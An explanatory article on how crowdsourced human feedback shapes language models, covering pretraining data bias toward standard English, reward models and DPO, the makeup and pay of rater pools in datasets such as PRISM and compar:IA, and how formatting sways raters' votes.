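# Crowdsourced human feedback for language models: dialects, cultures, changing usage and bias

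## How does feedback from many people change a language model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to do this from a very large collection of writing. Developers then adjust the models using judgements of the answers they give. Crowd feedback means such judgements from many people, whether paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users. A rater is anyone who compares or scores the answers.

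Developers turned to feedback because nobody can write down a rule that separates good answers from bad ones. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Preference tuning is any training that uses people's choices between answers to make a model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers have since come to hope that feedback from a wide enough range of raters could also fit a model to ways of speaking and living that its original training text barely covers.

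### What the first stage of training puts in

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually followed more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and styles, but not a habit of answering questions. Lambert illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had only been pretrained, gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further tuning, gave a two-sentence answer.

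Pretraining needs so much text that developers take most of it from the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that it usually takes between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that one Common Crawl release from late 2025 was 42.08% English, followed by Russian at 6.48%. English similarly leads when whole websites are counted, with 49.5% of sites in August 2026, compared with about 6% each for Spanish and German, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Developers' choices can make English's share of the training data much higher. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) cites figures of about 93% for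 GPT-3 and about 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2, which date from 2020 to 2023.

The English text itself comes disproportionately from certain places and writers. In a widely used cleaned version of Common Crawl, servers in the United States hosted an estimated 51.3% of the content and servers in India 3.4%. A small, active minority of users writes most of what is on the web, and Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that this minority leans towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Common Crawl also leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media.

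Cleaning narrows the text further. One popular method trains a small language model on Wikipedia and discards any web page to which that model assigns too low a probability. Ziems and colleagues explain that such a filter mostly keeps standard American English written in the third person and in a neutral, semi-formal register, and tends to discard minority dialects. Whole regions can be nearly absent from the data. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit in which South American material averaged less than 0.2% of the data, and links such gaps to models recalling facts about events in Brazil less well than facts about events in the United States.

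Nayeem and Rafiei measured one of these imbalances. They assembled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms that differ in spelling or vocabulary, and used a program, not raters, to count both forms in six pretraining collections. The American share of spelling matches ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. For vocabulary, it ranged from 61% to 75%. An even split would not necessarily be fair, since the United States has several times as many people as Britain. But schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria, Australia and elsewhere also follow British conventions, so the shortfall affects far more people than the British. British English is also prestigious and well documented, so less favoured varieties are likely to be even more underrepresented.

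The same thing happens in other languages. *PashtoCorp* (2026), a collection of 1.25 billion words of Pashto, draws 87.8% of its text from news and web crawls, mainly from outlets based in Afghanistan. It over-represents the Kandahari and Yousafzai dialects and has too little Pashto from Pakistan and the diaspora. The words it lacked when compared with a separate set of informal Pashto included colloquialisms, informal verb forms and social-media spellings.

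Web text is called "homogeneous training data" because most of it is in one language, uses a few standard forms of that language and reflects the outlook of a fairly narrow set of writers, even though its topics and authors vary enormously. A model trained to predict the likeliest continuation will use that language, those forms and that outlook by default.

### The forms that feedback takes

People can tell a developer what they think of a model's answers in several ways, and each enters training differently.

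| Form | What the person supplies | What developers do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Written example answer | A model answer to a prompt | Train the model to predict it, token by token |
| Comparison | A choice among candidate answers to one prompt | Train a reward model, or tune the language model directly |
| Score | A number, often 1 to 5, for a single answer | Pair a high-scoring answer with a lower one to make a comparison |
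| Arena vote | A choice between answers from two unnamed models on a public website, with ties allowed | Rank models; the votes can also serve as comparisons |
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on one answer during ordinary use | Tune with methods that need no pairs, or monitor quality |
| Free-text reason or edit | A comment on the answer, or a corrected version | Train on the correction, or use the comment as a richer signal |

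Preference tuning relies mainly on comparisons between candidate answers. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers, 50 of which used human feedback to steer large language models. Almost all of these relied on paid crowdworkers. Raters usually saw two answers, though one project showed four and another as many as nine. Most interfaces gave raters no way to say that none of the answers was good. AI models now often judge the answers instead of people.

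That omission matters because a comparison records only that a rater preferred one answer to another, and both may have been wrong. Much of the detail in the ratings is also lost before training. Some projects have asked raters to mark on an eight-step scale how strongly they preferred one answer, then kept only which answer they preferred.

### From one comparison to a score

Suppose a user asks what to bring when a friend invites her round for tea. In much of northern England, "tea" is the evening meal. Answer A suggests a pudding or a bottle of wine, and answer B suggests a packet of biscuits. A rater from Leeds prefers A. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up one comparison.

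In the classic method the comparison goes to a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects rewards to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers. Only the gap between them counts, so adding ten to both changes nothing. With no gap the formula gives 50%. With a gap of 1 it gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

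If the untrained reward model gives A a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 1.2, the gap is −1, and the formula gives the rater's actual choice, A, a probability of 27%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of that probability, here 1.31, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the penalty by raising A's reward and lowering B's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to one minus the probability, so a badly wrong prediction changes the parameters much more than a confident correct one. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

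The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has one underlying strength and that people's choices are noisy readings of it. If 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting gap between their strengths is about 1. The gap is the same whether the other 27 raters were unsure or came from places where "tea" means a drink rather than a meal. The formula has no term for who the rater was, and later training can amplify the majority's preference.

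### From scores to a changed model

The reward model now stands in for the raters. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what the raters judged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which also keeps the answers varied. The quantity to maximise is

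average reward − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over the answers the tuned model gives, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. The problem has an exact solution. Dividing through by β and rearranging turns it into a distance between the tuned model and one particular distribution over answers. That distance cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two match. The best possible tuned model is therefore the distribution itself:

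new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by a constant makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. β (beta) sets how much reward it takes to change the model's probabilities. A reward advantage equal to β multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about 2.7. The smaller β is, the further the model moves from where it started, so at small values even slight preferences change it substantially.

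The following table applies the formula to an answer whose reward is 1 point above that of every alternative.

| Starting probability | After tuning, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 99.96% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 96% |
| One in a million | 0.00027% | 0.00074% | 2.2% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real training only approximates this optimum, but the optimum shows that the same approval from raters has very different effects depending on how common the answer was to begin with.

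Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. If the best tuned model follows from the rewards, then the rewards can be read off from how far the tuned model has moved: an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, so the constant cancels. What remains is a penalty that one can compute from the language model alone:

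loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from the starting model, and σ(z) is again 1/(1 + exp(−z)). When training starts, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a 50/50 guess. Each training step raises the probability of the answer about pudding and wine and lowers that of the answer about biscuits. The steps are largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

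DPO is simpler to run and takes less compute, and developers have used it or its variants for many well-known models, including Llama 3. Its loss rewards only a wider gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. The lost probability shifts to other answers, possibly ones that no rater looked at. How much this matters for minority usage is still unclear.

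### Selecting from what is already there

The result in the bottom row of the table, that a starting probability of zero stays zero, holds for any reward and any β. A language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, so the limit is a practical one. Raters can only choose among the candidate answers on their screens, which are samples of what the model tends to write. An answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries will appear in about one pair out of 500, so raters may never get the chance to choose it.

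Nayeem and Rafiei searched 21 public datasets from the later stages of training for British and American spellings. In the datasets that hold preferences, reward-model data and safety judgements, 81% of the matches were American. This suggests that raters often compare two answers that both use American spelling. A rater in Lagos who strongly prefers British spelling has no way to ask for it in that case.

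Repeated rounds of tuning loosen the constraint. Developers often tune a model, collect comparisons of its new answers, and tune again. If the second round uses the first round's model as its starting point, the exponential factors multiply, so two rounds with the same rewards and the same β work like one round with half the β. An answer that starts at 0.1% can become more likely this way, but only if it appears often enough in the early rounds for raters to find it or the reward model generalises correctly from similar answers.

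Written examples and edits avoid the problem because they bring in text from outside the model, but imitating them may overwrite abilities that selecting among the model's own outputs leaves intact. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate city streets from instructions such as "north" and "east", and was then tested on "left" and "right". Training on example solutions cut its accuracy per step from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning, which works on the model's own attempts, raised it from 80.8% to 91.8%. The task has correct answers and involved no raters, so the result is only indirect evidence about preferences.

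Lambert has defended the elicitation theory, in which later training draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers reworked the later stages and left most of the pretraining unchanged. He now thinks the theory fits light tuning best. The heaviest reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can check, seems to build skills that were barely visible beforehand. No existing program can check whether a reply suits a speaker of Waziri Pashto, so the elicitation theory is the safer guide for dialect and culture, where the effect of raters' feedback depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

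### Dialect, culture and changing usage

Researchers have asked feedback to adapt models to three things, and the raw material differs for each.

A dialect is a form of a language shared by the people of a region or social group, with its own words, grammar and pronunciation. The standard variety is the form that schools, publishers and government favour. It has that position because its speakers have power and prestige, not because it communicates better, and linguists regard it as one variety among others. African American English, for example, has its own consistent grammatical rules, which differ from those of mainstream American English. Dialects appear only sparsely in pretraining text. *DialectGen* (2025) counted dialect words in two large collections used to train the text-reading parts of image generators, and found far fewer of them than of their standard equivalents. For words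 that have one meaning in the standard variety and another in Indian English, it counted no uses of the Indian meaning in either collection. A rater who knows that meaning would be trying to promote a usage that the model initially has almost no chance of producing.

Culture covers the practices, values, knowledge and expectations that members of a group share, from how to address an elder to what counts as a polite refusal. Researchers can seldom measure all of this, so they usually use a country or a language as a proxy. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) surveyed work on representing differences in human preferences and sorted 29 studies by whose judgements were the target. Countries and regions accounted for 17 of the 38 entries in their scheme, more than any other category. They warn against treating country, language, values and practices as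 interchangeable. A model that matches the average answer in Nigeria may not suit people in either Kano or Lagos, and Spanish speakers in Madrid and La Paz have different ways of life despite their common language. A model may still have knowledge of other cultures, since much English writing describes other societies, often from an outsider's perspective.

The problem is most severe when usage changes. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. Words coined later are missing from that data, and words that have since changed meaning appear only in their older sense. New slang also tends to spread through social media, much of which Common Crawl cannot collect because it requires a login. A rater who knows a new word can vote for an answer that uses it correctly, but only if the model produces one, which is unlikely unless the user's message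 shows what the word means.

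## Who gives the feedback, and in which languages?

Training data includes votes for the Indian English sense of a word, or for new slang, only if someone recruits people who would vote that way. In 2022 the best-known projects each relied on a small pool of raters, who worked almost entirely in English. Larger and more varied groups have since given feedback, mostly for datasets that researchers, volunteers and the French government have published. The feedback that leading laboratories collect privately is much harder to examine.

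### The contractor pools of 2022

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, learned from about 40 contractors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured how well applicants spotted harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Those who passed ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. More than 96% of the data was in English.

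Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Although the contractors came from several countries, their work did not cover a similar range of languages. OpenAI generally told them to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, though some used a translation service for simple instructions in unfamiliar languages.

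To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. When contractors judged the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also checked how much the results depended on these particular contractors. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. New raters also preferred InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. But the new raters came from the same two suppliers, so the result may not extend to people outside that labour market.

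The preferences of OpenAI's researchers and customers also shaped the model, along with those of the contractors. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from customers, who had been admitted from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. Ziems and colleagues observe that in data work, the manager or client who commissions the labels often decides which values take priority.

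Anthropic, the developer of Claude, relied mainly on workers in the United States for its HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company invited experienced US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and hired others on Upwork. It also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workforce. Spot checks suggested that this group's data was considerably worse, but Anthropic did not compare the data systematically.

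About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's feedback data. Anthropic chose which workers to keep by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. The workers' choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Selecting raters for their prose may also favour people who write standard English confidently. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) counts 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 raters in the published dataset.

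### Volunteers in dozens of languages

OpenAssistant, an open project to build a free chatbot, used volunteers instead of contractors. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 people took part through a website, where they earned points and places on a leaderboard. Because the volunteers wrote most of the answers as well as the prompts, they could supply wording that no model would have produced. They also ranked one another's answers. But the reward models learned from this human writing and then had to score a language model's writing. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why reinforcement learning helped their models less than it had helped OpenAI's.

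The project covered 35 languages, but very unevenly. Of the 161,443 messages listed in OpenAssistant's *Dataset Card for OASST1*, 71,956 (45%) are in English and 43,061 (27%) are in Spanish. No other language reaches 6%. Twenty-two of the languages have fewer than 1,000 messages each and together make up about 5% of the total. The counts also don't follow the number of speakers. Catalan has 2,260 messages and Basque 947, while Arabic has 666, Bengali 82 and Esperanto 59. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the English share to the project's origins among English-speaking programmers, and the Spanish share to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning.

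The volunteers were also alike in other ways. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. The survey went out on the project's chat server, so it probably over-represents the most active members, but those members matter most because a few of them contributed a large share of the data. The guidelines told volunteers to avoid grammatical errors in their messages and to mark down answers that errors made hard to read. A volunteer who mistook a feature of a dialect for an error would have penalised it.

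In 2024, the research arm of the AI company Cohere released Aya, a volunteer project covering 65 languages. Its contributors wrote and edited prompts and answers, so Aya gives developers examples for models to imitate, but not comparisons between answers.

### PRISM and its 1,500 raters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set out to record who each rater was. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person first filled in a questionnaire about their background, their values and how they thought a language model should behave. The researchers then asked each person to have six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community.

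Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The rater scored each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the model that scored highest. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, the project gathered 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers. Every score is linked to an anonymous rater ID, so other researchers can group the scores by age, religion, country or anything else in the questionnaire.

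PRISM's main limitation is language. Kirk and colleagues recruited only English speakers, and according to Zhang and colleagues, 1% of the comparisons are in other languages. For Britain and the United States, Prolific could supply samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, its workers were concentrated in Europe and North America. To keep the countries with the most workers from dominating the sample, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate national studies, but only in countries where Prolific had more than one eligible person. The final sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

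Background had some effect on what people talked about. Americans raised abortion more often than people from any other region, and older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people. Yet people of different backgrounds often asked the same things. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people wrote nearly identical prompts asking whether God exists. Raters still disagreed about the answers when their questions were the same, so differences in topic cannot explain all the differences in their scores.

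### How the choice of raters changes the winner

Kirk and colleagues then tested whether the make-up of the crowd affects which model ranks highest. They ranked the 21 models using scores from 1,246 people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. Their method uses a random walk from model to model, in which a step towards a model is more likely the more wins it has. The models where the walk spends the most time rank highest.

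Counting only the scores from one region changed some models' rankings considerably. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among raters in the United States. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Performance also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversation, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

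Some of this movement is probably chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random, support was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so which model wins among 100 people depends a good deal on luck. Most of the regional groups also came from only a few countries. An average for "Africa" or "Asia" in PRISM describes the English speakers whom Prolific could reach in those countries.

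In a further experiment, the researchers drew a panel from the US sample, chose the model that the panel rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. They repeated this many times with representative panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with panels of 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. They did the same for Britain.

Larger representative panels mostly made better choices. A panel of 100 appeared at least as likely as a smaller one to reach any given average score. Panels drawn from a single group tended to pick models that suited people outside the group less well. Panels of 100 white Americans achieved a better average result for the whole population than representative panels of the same size, but left non-white people worse off.

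No panel could have chosen a model that satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the US sample was a rater's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the opening answers. These experiments selected from finished models, so they measure how the choice of raters affects which model is preferred. The effect may be larger or smaller when the ratings are used to train a model.

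### A government arena for French

To address the shortage of data outside English, France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital department opened compar:IA, a public arena with a French interface, in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the arena had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. French accounted for 89.14% of the prompts and English for 8.55%. The French share was about 1.5% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a widely used set of conversations from an earlier arena.

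Visitors to compar:IA need no account and receive no pay. This makes it easy to take part, but it means the site collects almost nothing about its raters. Someone who writes a prompt in French may have grown up in Marseille, Montreal or Dakar, so researchers cannot tell from the votes whether speakers of different kinds of French want different answers.

The site had had more than 300,000 unique visitors, who cast less than one vote each on average. Schools and universities use it heavily, and prompts about science, technology and education make up 32% of the total. That share may soon rise, because a national platform for teaching digital skills has added compar:IA to its AI course, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026.

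Developers can train on only some of this data. The published datasets leave out the roughly 5% of conversations in which a language model detects personal information. Their terms also allow answers from proprietary models, and from some open ones, to be used only for analysis and evaluation. The team has been adapting the site to other languages since November 2025, and Denmark is the first country due to get its own dataset.

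### More comparisons, more people or more languages

The table sets these projects beside Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, collected in five countries.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Countries | Share not in English | How people joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | About 40 | Mostly the US and countries in Asia | Under 4% | Contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test |
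| HH (2022) | 169,352 | 115 | Mainly the US | 0% | Mechanical Turk and Upwork |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 461,292 quality ratings, plus rankings | Over 13,500 | Worldwide, no count | 55% of messages | Unpaid volunteers on an open website |
| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 | 1,500 | 75, by birth | 1% | Prolific, £9 an hour |
| compar:IA (to February 2026) | Over 250,000 votes | Unknown; over 300,000 visitors | Unknown | 91% of prompts | Unpaid visitors to a government website |
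| Community Alignment (2026) | 233,319 | 3,603 | 5 | 66% | Data-labelling platform, $28–90 an hour |

A feedback dataset can grow in comparisons, people or languages without growing in the other two. HH has six times as many comparisons as PRISM, but they come from one-thirteenth as many people. PRISM's raters were born in 75 countries, yet almost all of its text is in English. compar:IA has more votes than either HH or PRISM has comparisons, but nearly all of its prompts are in one language. OpenAssistant covers seven times as many languages as Community Alignment, but most of OpenAssistant's languages have too few messages for a model to learn much from them.

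When people disagree, extra comparisons cannot make up for missing people. Suppose that *n* raters each give *m* judgements, and that a developer wants to know the average preference of the population they come from. The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would change if the developer started again with new raters, is

variance = P/n + E/(n × m)

P is the variation between people's settled preferences, and E is the variation in one person's judgements from one occasion to the next. More judgements from the same raters reduce only the second term. If P and E both equal 1, the variance of the estimate is 0.0087 with 115 raters and 169,352 comparisons, and 0.0007 with PRISM's 1,500 raters and 27,172 comparisons. PRISM's variance is about a twelfth as large, even though it has less than a sixth as many comparisons.

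That calculation makes HH look better than it is, because it assumes that all the raters did equal amounts of work. If 20 people supplied 80% of the comparisons, the 115 raters are equivalent to at most about 31 equally active ones. P is small for questions of fact, where a few careful raters may be enough, but it could be large for questions such as how to address an elder or comfort a grieving friend.

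The formula also assumes that raters are a random sample of the population the developer cares about, which isn't true of any of these datasets. Adding more people of the same kind makes the estimate more stable but no more representative. Thousands more volunteers like OpenAssistant's would mainly give a more precise estimate of what young men interested in AI prefer.

### Recruitment and pay

Most companies buy labelled data from specialist firms, which look for inexpensive labour. Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) describes student Cunyan Ma's map, which connects 13 data-labelling firms with 141 corporate customers and with work sites in 31 countries. The map is incomplete and covers every kind of labelling, from photographs to chatbot answers, but it shows that workers in many countries already help build AI. These workers do not necessarily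 give feedback in their own languages. OpenAI's contractors from the Philippines and Bangladesh, for example, were judging answers in English.

Pay varies widely. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes a Venezuelan woman in Medellín who works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, advertised work at $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, in the Malay spoken in Malaysia and in writing code in Spanish. Scale AI told AFP that it pays at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller and union official, said that some people work 20 hours a day for little or sometimes no pay.

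Workers recruited for low pay in poor countries are not a cross-section of the population. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed workers from 30 countries, told AFP that they are generally between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education. Their ranks are likely to include few older people, people without reliable internet, or people who seldom read or write the standard variety, who are often the people who use a local dialect most.

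Conditions can be poor in rich countries too. The Communications Workers of America, a union, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median paid week was 29 hours. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for waiting. At the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would cut real pay to under $12 an hour. A union's survey may attract workers with complaints, and the sample included people who rate search results as well as chatbot answers.

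The survey also found problems that could affect the quality of the judgements. About 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had inadequate training. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A hurried rater has little reason to check whether an unfamiliar idiom is a mistake.

Research projects have more freedom to choose their raters. Kirk and colleagues paid everyone £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Zhang and colleagues paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on the rater's country and level of education. They also added training, attention checks and human audits of the raters' written reasons. Careful recruitment on this scale is expensive, which helps explain why such datasets are rare.

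### Experts and AI judges in 2026

As models improve, laboratories need raters who can tell whether the answer to a difficult question is correct. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a market in which brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier supply programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to companies including OpenAI and Meta. Rates can exceed $150 an hour. These experts write difficult prompts as well as evaluating models, so only part of their work is crowd feedback.

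The move to experts could help with languages, since a fluent Malay speaker counts as an expert when buyers pay for feedback in Malay. It could also narrow the crowd, because a broker looking for a lawyer will select for formal education and professional writing. The lawyer will spend her time on contracts, and though she may speak Nigerian Pidgin at home, no one will ask her what a good answer in Pidgin looks like.

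Developers also replace raters with other language models. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model receives a prompt, two answers and a written principle, such as a preference for the less harmful answer, and chooses the answer that better fits the principle. Developers then train a reward model on these choices, as they would on people's choices. People still write the principles, but they don't have to read each pair of answers.

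It is unclear how much general crowds still contribute to the leading commercial models. The reporting on brokers gives job titles and rates of pay, but not the share of comparisons that experts, ordinary raters and AI judges each supply. Laboratories still use general crowds for at least some research. Meta's researchers gathered the Community Alignment dataset from 3,603 people in five countries, but this does not show what Meta uses to tune its products.

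AI judges can supply almost unlimited comparisons, but they add no people, so they increase *m* in the formula above and leave *n* unchanged. An AI judge's preferences come from its pretraining and from whoever supplied the feedback that tuned it, so it may repeat the choices of a much earlier and smaller crowd. Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM to calibrate such judges against a wider range of people, though PRISM could do this only for English speakers.

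## What do raters reward, and what do they miss?

Recruiting a wider range of raters helps only if their votes convey what they know. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, the same as a yes or no. If the answers differ in accuracy, tone, length and fit with the request, a rater would need four bits to record which one is better on each. Instead, she must combine these judgments into one vote, deciding for herself how much each quality matters. If she prefers a friendly, well-organised answer that gets a date wrong, the wrong date enters the training data as part of the preferred answer.

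### What people weigh and what they ask for

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined which errors lower raters' scores. One group of Prolific workers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, including repetition, irrelevance and factual mistakes. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the scores most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the text the user had supplied lowered them much less.

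Yet people say they value truth. PRISM's 1,500 raters had described in their own words how an AI should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these descriptions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and every other value in less than a quarter. But some raters took truthfulness to mean claims with sources, some took it to mean expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. Others attached conditions, such as that the AI should never sound human unless the user asked it to. Raters can't express these definitions or conditions by voting between two answers.

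Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also fact-checked 50 PRISM conversations. Only 12 contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the rater had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. Raters' knowledge and beliefs mattered a lot. An expert in Italian comics kept testing a model until they caught it making something up, while another rater dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. Fifty conversations are too few to show how often raters prefer the less accurate answer.

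### Bold type and varied vocabulary

The French arena compar:IA has enough votes to measure how presentation relates to winning. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 of its votes on French conversations, excluding ties. The raters were anonymous visitors to the site. For each vote, the researchers reconstructed the text the visitor could see at the time.

Popular models may also be the ones that use a lot of formatting, so a simple comparison of winning and losing answers would mix up the two. To separate them, the researchers added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

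P(A wins) = σ(sA − sB + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

sA and sB are the general strengths of the two models. Each d is the difference, in standard deviations, between the two answers on one feature, such as the amount of bold text. Each w is the weight that best fits the votes. The table converts the weights into changes in the odds of winning when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer.

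| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The vocabulary measure is the share of distinct words in a 50-token window, averaged as the window slides through the answer. It hardly depends on the answer's length, unlike a simple count of distinct words. Readability and average sentence length made little difference.

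These effects are modest for any one vote. In an otherwise even contest, 11% better odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%, and 16.8% better odds raise it to 53.9%. Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more bold text and lists, so we can't tell from the votes exactly how much each feature contributes. Length improved the odds by 44.6% among short answers but by only 6.3% among long ones.

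Small advantages can change a ranking considerably over many thousands of votes. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting alone, Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When they adjusted for all the features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell the most, by 48 places.

compar:IA's public leaderboard already corrects for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, the correction lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and dropped Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. That may look more plausible to people who follow AI, but it does not show that the corrected ranking is a better measure of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their own rankings with seven tests of ability that do not use people's votes. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw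 ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction. The formatting correction slightly lowered the match with all seven tests, though chance could explain the differences.

Clear structure can make an answer better, so the correction may remove real quality along with bias. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings and running an experiment that randomly varies the formatting while keeping the words the same. They also found that bold text improved the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange but by only 3.1% after several, while the effect of vocabulary hardly changed. People may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work. But they also chose whether to continue, so the two sets of votes may come from different kinds of people or tasks.

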